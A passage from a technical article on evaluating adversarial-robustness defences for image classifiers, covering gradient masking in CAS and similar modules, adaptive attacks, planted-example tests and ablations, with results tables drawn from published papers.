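| Final layer and modules, weight 2 | 56.06 | 49.76 | 54.94 | 50.62 |
| Final layer and modules, weight 10 | 56.03 | 47.47 | 49.35 | 47.70 |
| Final layer and modules, weight 100 | 56.02 | 47.04 | 48.36 | 46.74 |
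| Both modules only (weight ∞) | 56.02 | 47.06 | 48.31 | 46.55 |
| First module only | 55.99 | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 |
| Second module only | 82.68 | 87.87 | 87.79 | 87.72 |
| Network without CAS, final layer | 55.11 | 46.62 | 45.95 | 44.72 |

When PGD-100 targets only the final layer, the network classifies more images correctly after the attack than before it. Accuracy falls steadily as the attack gives the modules more weight, and an attack on the first module alone brings it down to 43.22%. The other three search methods also do the most damage when they target the first module alone. Under PGD-100, the choice of target changed the accuracy of CIFS by only about 4 points, compared with 45 for CAS.

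### What happened to the gain

At weight 2, the final layer and each of the two modules count equally. Under PGD-20 at that weight, CAS scores 3.14 points higher than the network without it, slightly more than the 2.38 points Bai and colleagues found with their joint attack. When the attacker targets only the first module, CAS scores lower than the network without it, by 1.33 points under PGD-20, 1.77 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.50 under PGD-100.

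The pattern holds on two other datasets. Under PGD-100, CAS scores 43.75% on SVHN, while the plain network scores 45.81%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the scores are 59.51% and 60.99%. These results remove the evidence that CAS makes a network more robust, but because all these accuracies are upper bounds, gaps of one or two points don't prove that it makes a network less robust.

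The difference between the two papers seems to come from the attack rather than the training. Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing method and retrained CAS themselves, so a careless or unfavourable retraining could have produced a weak network. But at weight 2 the retrained network reproduces the original gain, and its clean accuracy is within 0.06 points of the 86.79% that Bai and colleagues report.

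The re-test doesn't cover the main CAS network of Bai and colleagues, which has one module, after the last block. The two teams also disagree about whether CAS helps against AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues found that it raised accuracy at the end of training from 41.90% to 44.74%. Yan and colleagues, using two of the attacks in the set on 2,000 images, found that it lowered accuracy from 44.00% to 42.70%. Neither paper states which output's loss AutoAttack maximised on the CAS networks, and that detail could decide the result because the defence is so sensitive to the target.

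### Why an attack on the final loss can fail

In CAS, a tiny change to the image almost never changes the module's guess, so the gradient of the final loss treats the chosen column of multipliers as fixed. A larger change could alter the guess and select a different column.

This could explain slow progress, but not why the attack raises accuracy. The signs of the multipliers may explain that. Suppose a CAS module sits directly before the final layer of a network with two channels, ears and wheels. The module and the final layer both give ears a weight of 1 for cat and −1 for truck, and give wheels the opposite weights. A picture of a cat averages 1.0 for ears and 0.8 for wheels, and the attacker can change each average by up to 0.3.

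The module scores cat at 0.2 and truck at −0.2, so it guesses cat and multiplies ears by 1 and wheels by −1. The final score for cat is 1.0 × 1 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 1.8. The module has reversed the sign of the wheel channel, and the final layer reverses it again, so wheels now count as evidence for a cat. An attacker who follows the final loss will therefore remove wheels from the picture:

| | Ears | Wheels | Module's guess | Final score, cat | Final score, truck |
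|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 0.8 | Cat | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Attack on the final loss | 0.7 | 0.5 | Cat | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Attack on the module's loss | 0.7 | 1.1 | Truck | −1.8 | 1.8 |

The attack on the final loss lowers the score for "cat" but leaves the module's guess as secure as before. The attack on the module's loss adds wheels, which makes the module switch columns, and the final prediction changes as a result.

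More generally, suppose the final layer has the same weights M as the module. Raising the average of channel i by a small amount changes the module's margin for a wrong class c over the true class y in proportion to

M(i, c) − M(i, y)

and changes the final margin in proportion to

M(i, ŷ) · [M(i, c) − M(i, y)]

where ŷ is the module's guess. The two attacks agree about every channel with a positive multiplier and disagree about every channel with a negative one. A channel that mainly signals one of ten classes will probably have negative weights for many of the others, so negative multipliers could be common.

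An attack on the final loss can even correct a mistake. If the cat picture has averages of 0.8 for ears and 1.0 for wheels, the module wrongly predicts truck, and truck's final score is the sum of the two averages. The attacker tries to increase that score by raising both averages. If the permitted pixel changes can raise ears by 0.5 but wheels by only 0.2, the averages become 1.3 and 1.2. The module then switches to cat, making the final prediction correct.

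### How well the explanation fits

The result for the second module fits this account. If "first" means nearer the input, the second module receives channels that the first has already multiplied. The gradient of the second module's loss, like that of the final loss, then passes back through the first module's fixed column, and the attack fails in the same way, at 87.72%. Only the gradient of the first module's loss reaches the pixels without passing through a column of multipliers, which would also explain why targeting both modules is 3.33 points weaker than targeting the first alone.

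At weight 1, lengthening the attack from 20 to 100 steps raises accuracy from 52.86% to 56.02%. A longer attack should lower accuracy, and it does so by 2.07 points when the attacker targets only the first module. At weight 0, even single-step FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does. These results are also what we'd expect if the final loss leads the search away from adversarial examples.

Over-scaled logits are a less likely cause of the failure. They stopped PGD in Croce and Hein's test, but the Carlini–Wagner attack should work despite them, and it fails just as badly at weight 0.

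CIFS shows that a hard choice isn't enough to stop an attack. The probe in its last block is linear, so the mask there stays fixed until the top two classes change. Yet an attack on the final loss alone lowers CIFS's accuracy almost as much as the strongest joint attack does. CIFS differs in that it never uses negative multipliers, and its two-class masks may also make the later layers rely more on the image, which the attacker can change.

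This whole account is an inference from the published formulas. Yan and colleagues observe that CAS fails when attackers concentrate on its modules, but they don't say why, and neither team tests the role of the signs. The failure might also have a simpler cause in the attack code. If the program left the network in training mode while searching for perturbations, the true label would have chosen the column, and the attack would have targeted multipliers that the network may not use at test time. Reading the evaluation code would settle this. To test the account, an evaluator could count the negative multipliers and record how often the module's guess changes during an attack at weight 0.

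Whatever the cause, an evaluator who attacked only the final layer of this network would have encountered a clear case of gradient masking. Under PGD-100, attacking the first module fooled the network on 56.78% of images, while the network was wrong on 11.76% after the attack on the final loss. The attack on the final loss therefore missed a successful perturbation on at least 45.02% of images.

### Hard choices in every layer

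The defence k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Its designers intended this hard cutoff to make the gradient useless. They reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD but ran it for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image gradually in a random direction and plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next highest. The gap alternated between level stretches and sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input, so the gradient at any point describes only the short stretch before the next jump.

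The final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 copies of the image, each with random noise about as large as the perturbation limit. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%. A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training scores about 45% under PGD-100, so k-winners-take-all had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

Averaging over noise does not seem to help against CAS. Bai and colleagues measured 53.20% accuracy under a 100-step averaged attack, compared with 48.88% under plain PGD-20. Random noise probably rarely changes the guess of an adversarially trained module, so nearly all the noisy copies use the same column and their gradients omit the same effect. With CAS, the attacker can use the module's own loss instead. This isn't possible with k-winners-take-all, which has no auxiliary classifier.

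### Telling a robust module from a weak attack

The easiest check on an attack is to vary the attack weight, including both extremes. If Yan and colleagues had stopped at weight 2, CAS would have looked almost 6 points better under PGD-100 than the plain network. A large change in accuracy from one weight to another shows that some of the attacks tried are far from the strongest possible, though the best one found may also be.

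When a defence has several modules, the evaluator has to attack them both singly and together, because neither approach is always stronger. Attacking the first module alone works best against CAS, but under PGD-100, attacking both modules of CIFS does more damage than attacking either one alone.

More steps and more random starting points should not weaken an attack if the attacker keeps the best perturbation found so far. If accuracy rises with the number of steps, as it did for CAS at weight 1, the attack is probably following a misleading loss. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarting an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. Kulkarni and Weng checked their own defence with a version of AutoAttack that used 200 steps and ten starting points in its PGD attacks, instead of 100 steps and one.

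#### Attacks without gradients

Another common check for gradient masking is whether a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. Kulkarni and Weng used this check to find masking in two earlier test-time defences, CAAA and SODEF, which both lost more accuracy to a black-box attack than to AutoAttack.

For CAS, this check would have given false reassurance. *FACM* (2022), which proposes another competing defence, reports these accuracies for a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10:

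| Attack | TRADES | TRADES+CAS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.83% | 46.92% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 34.4% | 65.2% |
| NAttack (black-box) | 69% | 80% |

CAS lowers the network's accuracy by 4 to 5 points under the white-box attacks, and the re-test by Yan and colleagues also found a decrease. Under the black-box attacks, CAS appears to raise accuracy by 30.8 and 11 points. The black-box tests used only the first 1,000 and the first 200 test images. But Square Attack left accuracy 22.5 points higher than AutoAttack did, even though its perturbation limit was larger (0.05 instead of about 0.031).

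The signs of the multipliers could also explain this. A black-box attack uses only the final scores. As long as the module's prediction stays the same, removing wheels from the cat picture improves those scores for the attacker, whether the attacker discovers this through a gradient or repeated queries. A white-box attacker can run the same search on the module's scores instead, which would be a fairer gradient-free test of CAS.

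#### A smooth stand-in for the hard choice

The attacker can also replace the hard choice with a smooth one when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real network forwards to get its true output, then computes the gradient backwards with a similar differentiable function in place of the hard choice.

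For CAS, a natural choice is an average of all the columns, weighted by the module's class probabilities:

m(i) = Σ p̂(c) · M(i, c), summed over all classes c

Here p̂ is the softmax of the module's scores divided by a temperature T. As T approaches zero, the average becomes the single column that CAS uses.

In the cat picture with 1.0 for ears and 0.8 for wheels, a tiny increase in wheels changes cat's final score at a rate of +1 if the column stays fixed. With T = 1, the smooth stand-in adds a second effect. More wheels make truck more probable, which moves the multipliers towards the truck column and changes cat's final score at a rate of −1.73. The total is −0.73, so the attacker now adds wheels, which is the right direction. The temperature has to be chosen carefully, because at T = 0.05 the second effect shrinks to −0.05 and the attacker goes back to removing wheels. Neither Bai and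 colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report an attack of this kind on CAS. Such an attack could be stronger than a module-only attack because it also takes the final layer into account.

### Planting an adversarial example

None of these checks shows directly that an attack can find adversarial examples in a given network. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that does. They change the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

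1. Draw 999 random points from inside the permitted region around the image, and one from a corner of the region, where every pixel value has changed by the full limit.
2. Run the image and all these points through the network up to its last layer, without changing any weights.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner point and one for the image and the 999 inner points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
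4. Run the attack on the new two-class network, starting from the original image.

The corner point is an adversarial example because it lies within the limit and the new network classifies it differently from the image. If the attack finds no adversarial example for that image, it is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95.

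The score means little if the task is so easy that random guessing does nearly as well, so they also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. To make the task harder, they move the new layer's decision boundary closer to the corner point, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. The test can also be too hard, if its adversarial examples are more difficult to find than the real network's. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack can't do this on any version where random guessing does clearly worse, it fails the test.

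The test flagged eleven of the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which stronger attacks can break. One attack scored 0.04 on the test. Its code let the running statistics that batch normalisation uses to rescale features change during the attack. Freezing those statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

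The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because its two-class network is built to classify every unaltered image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, as random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time.

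An evaluation that fails the test can't support its claim, but the defence might still be robust. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to support the claim.

### How the test could apply to a module

A CAS module's classifier is a linear layer on channel averages, the form the test was designed for. To check a module-only attack, an evaluator could freeze the layers before the module, train a two-class linear layer on their channel averages and run the same attack on it. MART+CAS would be a good candidate, because the Margin Decomposition attack clearly did more damage to it than PGD-20 did. Passing the test would only support a claim about the module's guess.

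Checking an attack on the whole network is harder. If the evaluator replaced only the final layer, a random corner point would rarely change the module's guess, so the planted example would usually use the same column as the original image. An attack on the final loss might find the planted example without ever switching columns, and so pass the test even if it doesn't reduce the real network's accuracy.

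Zimmermann and colleagues met a similar problem with defences that add a detector to reject adversarial inputs. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass the test if the detector rarely rejects anything. They therefore use two versions of the test, one in which the attack has to find an example that the detector accepts and another in which it has to find an example that the detector rejects. The attack from one published evaluation, which ignored the detector, scored only 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted both parts scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

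A CAS network could also have two versions of the test. In the first, the module would guess a different class at the planted point than at the original image, but its guess would stay the same at the inner points. An attack that treats the multipliers as fixed should usually fail this version. In the second, the module's guess would be the same at the planted point as at the original image, which should expose an attack that only tries to change the guess. An attack on the whole network should pass both versions.

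Random sampling would seldom produce a planted point for the first version, so the evaluator would have to take one from a successful module-only attack. The test would then leave out the images that make the module look robust, which are those on which that attack failed.

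## Whether parts that pass separate tests make a robust whole

A defence can fail even if every part of it resists attack, and one weak part does not always make the whole defence weak. The first point applies to the argument that a network is robust because its CAS module is robust.

Suppose an attacker can only change the brightness of an image, by up to 8 in either direction, and any change of 5 or more fools the classifier. Two detectors guard the classifier, and the defence rejects an image if either detector raises an alarm. Detector A misses changes of +5 or more, and detector B misses changes of −5 or less. An attacker can get past either detector alone, but no single change gets past both, so the combination stops every attack. Now suppose detector B instead misses changes of +6 or more. An attacker can still get past either detector alone, but a change of +6 now gets past both.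 Testing the detectors separately gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether one perturbation can defeat all the parts at once.

The rule for combining the outputs matters as much. If the defence rejected an image only when both detectors flagged it, the attacker would need to fool only one of them, and the original pair would fail too.

A combination can also be weaker than each of its parts. Suppose three classifiers vote, and each resists every attack on 60 of 100 images. All three resist on the same 40, and only one resists on each of the other 60. If a single perturbation can make the other two choose the same wrong class on each of those 60, the vote is safe on only 40 images. When one part feeds another, as in CAS, even a perfect part may not help. In one version of the cat and truck network, the module always guessed correctly and the final layer still failed.

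### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They looked for the smallest successful perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes (the L2 norm), so their figures aren't comparable with a limit of 8/255. If an attack has to defeat every part, the smallest perturbation that defeats the whole is at least as large as the smallest one that defeats the hardest part, and the question is how much larger.

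They chose three combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much.
- **Specialists+1** combines a general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the classes. If the general classifier and every specialist for a class agree on it, the defence accepts that class with full confidence.
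- **Three detectors**, which different teams had designed independently, each examine the image. The defence rejects it if any of them raises an alarm.

Each attack covered the whole combination. Against feature squeezing, He and colleagues followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions of the image together. Reducing the colour levels destroys the gradient, so they left that version out of the search but included it when checking whether an image had evaded the defence. Against the specialists, they added up the losses of every classifier that could output the target class. Against the detectors, they took the highest of the three alarm scores and built a classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", which it outputs whenever that score is above zero. Any image that this new classifier assigns to an ordinary wrong class has fooled the original classifier and all three detectors.

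These are the average perturbation sizes:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Parts attacked alone | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | Colour 3.86, smoothing 1.57 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | Colour 0.945, smoothing 0.205 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

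On MNIST, fooling the complete feature-squeezing defence took a perturbation 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. Fooling the specialists took one 81% larger than fooling a single classifier, but part of that increase is probably because the attack on the specialists had to reach a randomly chosen class, while the attack on the single classifier could reach any wrong one. The detectors increased the required perturbation by about 60%, but He and colleagues still describe it as imperceptible.

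On CIFAR-10, the complete feature squeezing defence appears easier to defeat than colour reduction, one of its parts. But an image that gets through the complete defence has nearly the same wrong prediction in all three versions, so it should also defeat colour reduction alone. The attack on colour reduction must therefore have missed smaller perturbations. It followed the gradients of the unprotected network and kept any image that happened to be misclassified after colour reduction too. Testing a part separately can thus overstate its strength, and attacking the whole defence can expose the error.

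He and colleagues also built adversarial images against one detector at a time and checked how often the same images got past the others:

| Images built against | Get past Gong | Get past Metzen | Get past Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They give this transfer as a reason that combining the detectors added so little. But images built against the Feinman detector rarely got past the other two, and the attack on all three still succeeded with a small perturbation. Low transfer from an attack on one part therefore doesn't show that the parts have no adversarial examples in common, because such an attack doesn't search for images that also fool the other parts.

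All the parts in this study were weak, so the study is evidence against building a strong defence out of weak parts. It doesn't test what happens when the parts are strong.

### Attack the whole, but aim at what matters

Tramèr and colleagues recommend both attacking the whole defence and targeting the few parts whose failure is enough to defeat it, two rules that seem to conflict. They also advise against adding loss terms unless an attack needs them.

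The rules are consistent once we separate the readout, which shows whether the attack succeeded, from the target that the attack optimises. The readout is always the result against the complete defence. The target can be whatever leads the search most reliably to a successful attack. If the gradient of the final output works, there is no reason to add anything to it. If several terms compete or one part blocks the gradient, a narrower target may work better, as it did when Yan and colleagues attacked only the first CAS module. Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke show how the choice of target depends on the defence.

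#### Two terms that have to stay small together

Roth and colleagues designed a detector based on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Let y be the class that the network predicts, i any other class and z the logits. For each i, the detector computes

s₁ + s₂, where s₁ = average over noise η of [z(x + η)ᵢ − z(x + η)ᵧ] and s₂ = z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ

The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, and s₁ is minus its average lead with noise. Their sum is the part of the lead that noise removes, and the detector rejects the image if the sum is too large for any class. With invented numbers, four images might look like this:

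| Image | s₂ (lead without noise) | s₁ (minus the lead with noise) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Adversarial image with very high confidence | 20 | −8 | 12 |
| Adversarial image that barely changes the prediction | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial image that imitates an ordinary one | 6 | −5 | 1 |

PGD tends to produce images like the one in the second row, because it keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong class. Averaging its gradient over the noise lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ unusually large, so the defence detects the attack through s₂. Attacks that minimise the perturbation stop close to the boundary between classes, as in the third row, where noise easily restores the original prediction. These attacks keep s₂ low, but the defence detects them through s₁.

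Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make an image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, this always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. They then averaged the matching objective over the noise, which also kept s₁ small, and the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

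The attack may not carry over to networks like those with CAS. Tramèr and colleagues point out that logits are hard to match in an adversarially trained network, so this attack would probably be less effective there.

#### One part that was enough

A generative classifier by Li and colleagues looks much harder to attack. To score each class, it runs three networks on random samples and adds up four terms. A separate detector then rejects unusual sets of class probabilities. The original attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero, even with very large perturbations.

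Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one, the cross-entropy of a predicted label, differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone and reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, although they had not designed the attack to evade it.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues attacked an even simpler target, the ordinary VGG network whose intermediate layer supplies the defence's input. They changed each image until its features at that layer matched those of a clean image from another class. This succeeded every time against the classifier and detector together, because every later part, however robust, received features that looked like those of an ordinary image of the wrong class.

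A CAS network has a similar bottleneck, since the module and the final layer both depend on the features that reach the module. But these features come from adversarially trained layers, so they should be harder to imitate than those of an ordinary VGG network.

#### Parts that had passed their own tests

The closest parallel to the CAS argument is a defence by Yin and colleagues, which pairs a classifier with ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. If the classifier predicts "dog", the dog detector accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues tested the detectors in isolation, then attacked the complete defence with their own loss function. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to be robust.

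The attack's loss had a flaw that mattered only when the parts worked together. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector already scored highest. If the classifier predicted "dog" but the truck detector had the highest score, the attack raised the truck detector's score, which the defence would not use. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

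A second version of the defence drops the classifier and predicts the class whose detector has the highest score. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Attacks with more steps and restarts lowered the results by only about one more point, so these figures may be close to the true values. The detectors provide some robustness, but much less than the original tests of the whole defence suggested.

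### Several auxiliary classifiers

Some designers argue that classifiers at different depths of a network fail on different perturbations, so an attacker will struggle to fool them all. Yu, Yu and Li (2019), in *AuxBlocks*, attached small classifiers to three intermediate layers of a VGG16 network and let them vote with the original output. They trained only on clean images. Unlike CAS, these classifiers don't change the features that later layers receive.

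Yu and colleagues did attack all the outputs together. They ran PGD on the sum of the four losses and measured 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.95% for the undefended network and 22.05% for an adversarially trained one. There are several reasons to doubt this comparison:

- Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually score about twice the 22.05% reported here. Yu and colleagues trained theirs adversarially for only five epochs. They also describe attacking it from an image that already contained a perturbation, which could take the total change beyond the limit.
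- Their formula for the adaptive attack uses the raw gradient and not its sign. Tramèr and colleagues found the same omission in the code of another defence, where the gradient was often so small that the attack hardly moved.
- A summed loss can rise because one classifier becomes extremely wrong, while a vote counts that classifier only once.

The last problem isn't always serious. EMPIR takes a vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the networks' probabilities. The average ignores the voting rule, but 100 steps of PGD on it still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

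The evidence for low transfer between the blocks is also weak. Yu and colleagues attacked one classifier at a time and found that the average loss of the others was lower than that of the attacked one, especially for small perturbations. They concluded that fooling one block isn't enough to fool the rest. But a classifier with a lower loss can still make a wrong prediction. If the attacked classifier has a loss of 8 and another has a loss of 4, the second gives the true class a probability of 1.8%. With ten classes, some wrong class must then have a probability of at least 10.9%, so the second classifier is also wrong.

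Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. After a two-step PGD attack on the original output, that output was correct on 53.99% of images, and the three blocks were correct on 60.96%, 53.58% and 53.92%. The attack therefore did as much damage to two blocks it did not target as to the original output.

*FACM* combines auxiliary classifiers with networks that reconstruct the image, then randomly selects some of these "correction modules" and averages their outputs. It measures the diversity of two modules by taking the images that at least one of them classifies correctly and calculating the share that only one does. In its main experiments, diversity grows with the strength of the attack, but those attacks target only the backbone. *FACM* reports that the modules also differ when the attacker knows the whole defence.

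FACM's designers also attacked the complete defence. On a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD left an accuracy of 0.61%, even with a limit of only 2/255. They also added a smaller version, without the reconstruction networks, to a network trained with TRADES:

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with the smaller FACM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.98% | 79.42% |
| PGD | 51.83% | 51.63% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 47.1% |
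| CW∞ | 48.54% | 61.78% |
| Square Attack (limit 0.05) | 34.4% | 72.6% |

The modules add nothing against AutoAttack, which an attacker can choose instead of the Carlini–Wagner and black-box attacks, where the designers emphasise the gains. The designers also say that selecting modules at random disrupts the estimates that black-box attacks rely on. This would weaken those attacks without making the network more robust.

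*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a similar effect in ensembles that choose a member at random. When the members shared an architecture and had only standard training, plain PGD found perturbations that worked against all of them. A more diverse ensemble resisted plain PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members.

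AutoAttack isn't always enough either. The defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" makes a prediction from several layers of one network and several noisy, rescaled copies of the image. For each class, it adjusts the layers' scores and keeps the third highest, so a single fooled layer should have little influence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports these accuracies on 100 images, with each attack in the table building on the one above it from PGD onwards:

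| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replace the third-highest rule with a mean during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing the rule with a mean gave the attacker a usable gradient from every layer. The evaluators then tested the resulting images on the defence with the original rule restored. This follows both of Tramèr and colleagues' rules, which are to search for attacks without the part that blocks the search, and to count an attack as successful only if it works against the whole defence.

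Attacks on several parts can contain errors. An earlier version of this evaluation ran in stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the result of the previous stage, which let the total reach ten times the permitted limit. The table contains the corrected figures. The evaluators now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

### Purifiers in front of a classifier

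Most recent evaluations of multi-part image defences concern purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. ME-Net, an early purifier, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues combined the gradients from 40 random choices of pixels and reduced the accuracy of ME-Net's adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%, while the same ResNet-18 scores over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to prepare the classifier for the worst cases.

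Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. If f is the purifier and g the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss L(g(f(x)), y) with respect to the original image x. *TARO* (2026) contrasts this gradient with that of the classifier's loss at the purified image, which leaves out how the purifier responds to changes in x. If the purifier runs an optimisation on each image, the attack also has to follow the gradient through every optimisation step.

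A common shortcut is to use BPDA with a stand-in that passes the image on unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, which alter a clean image only slightly. It works much less well for diffusion models, which make larger changes even to clean images. A failed attack of this kind may therefore be weak evidence that the defence is robust.

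Attacking with the full gradient takes a lot of computation but greatly lowers measured robustness. The designers of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.88%, and *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83% with full gradients averaged over the purifier's noise. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack through an entire diffusion defence took two days on two powerful graphics processors. It left nine of 64 initially correct images correctly classified, an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

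Randomness accounts for much of the remaining robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes a test that fixes the purifier's random numbers, so that the attacker faces the same noise during the search and the final check. DiffPure's accuracy then falls from 46% to 16.8%, so roughly 30 points seem to depend on the attacker not knowing the noise. Whether those points count as robustness depends on the threat model, because a real system could draw new random numbers for each image.

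Evaluators haven't settled on one test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) defines its threat model as a purifier followed by a classifier and acknowledges studies showing that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training.

A purifier can also fail a separate test and still make the classifier behind it harder to fool. The obvious test is whether it moves an attacked image closer to the clean original. Liu and Wei found that purification moved images further away on CIFAR-10, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise. With the noise fixed, purification shrank the spread of slightly different versions of an image from about 1.00 to 0.24, and Liu and Wei found that greater shrinkage went with greater genuine robustness.

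## Switching the module off and re-testing the whole network

An ablation directly tests whether a module helps, by removing it, attacking the whole network again and comparing the results. This measures the module's contribution to the final prediction rather than the module's own robustness. A purifier that an attacker can easily fool in a test of its own may still help the classifier behind it on the images where the attack fails. If the later layers don't use a module's output, it contributes nothing, however robust it is.

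The contribution is the network's true robust accuracy with the module minus its true robust accuracy without it. Attacks give only upper bounds on both, so each measured accuracy includes an overestimate, the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. Therefore

measured gain = true gain + (overestimate with the module − overestimate without it)

If a module makes adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer, the bracket is positive, and the ablation makes the module appear to add robustness when it doesn't.

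### Retraining and disabling

An evaluator can retrain the network without the module or disable the module in a trained network. Retraining produces the network the designers would have had without the module. Disabling the module leaves all the other weights unchanged and shows how much the trained network relies on it to classify images.

The two results can differ in either direction. Later layers may depend on the module, so disabling it does damage that retraining would have avoided. This would probably happen with CAS, whose later layers receive only multiplied channels during training. Or the module may have improved the backbone during training, and that improvement remains after the module is gone. In either case, the evaluator has to run the attack again on the changed network, because perturbations made for the original network may do less harm to it.

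### CAS without the multiplication

Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the CAS classifier and its loss in place, but without multiplying the channels in training or testing:

| Attack | Plain AT | CAS classifier, no multiplication | Full CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.27% | 83.42% | 86.79% |
| FGSM | 60.46% | 59.81% | 61.23% |
| PGD-20 | 46.50% | 44.20% | 48.88% |
| CW | 48.97% | 46.27% | 53.33% |

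Under PGD-20, the auxiliary classifier alone lowers accuracy by 2.30 points, and the multiplication raises it by 4.68. Bai and colleagues conclude that explicit channel suppression is essential to the improvement. The experiment rules out one alternative explanation, that CAS helps only because an extra classifier improves the features.

The ablation doesn't rule out that the multiplication mainly obstructs the attack. When Yan and colleagues re-tested CAS, moving the attack from the joint loss to the first module alone lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.47 points, almost as much as the multiplication adds here. Without the multiplication, the final loss no longer passes through a fixed column of multipliers, so an attack on that loss should work normally. The ablation therefore compares a network that is easy to attack properly with one that isn't.

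The comparison may also contain a smaller error in the opposite direction. Bai and colleagues don't state which loss they attacked in the network without multiplication. If they used the joint loss, the attack was partly aimed at a classifier that could no longer affect the final prediction, and 44.20% is too high. Repeating the comparison with the strongest attack on each network would address both problems.

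### FSR with parts of its features

FSR splits the features into a robust and a non-robust part, corrects the non-robust part and adds the two together. Kim and colleagues trained the full module and then passed only some of these features to the later layers. The "ensemble" column counts an image as broken if FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 or the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds:

| Features passed on | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
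|---|---|---|
| Robust part only | 47.89% | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part only | 33.11% | 28.39% |
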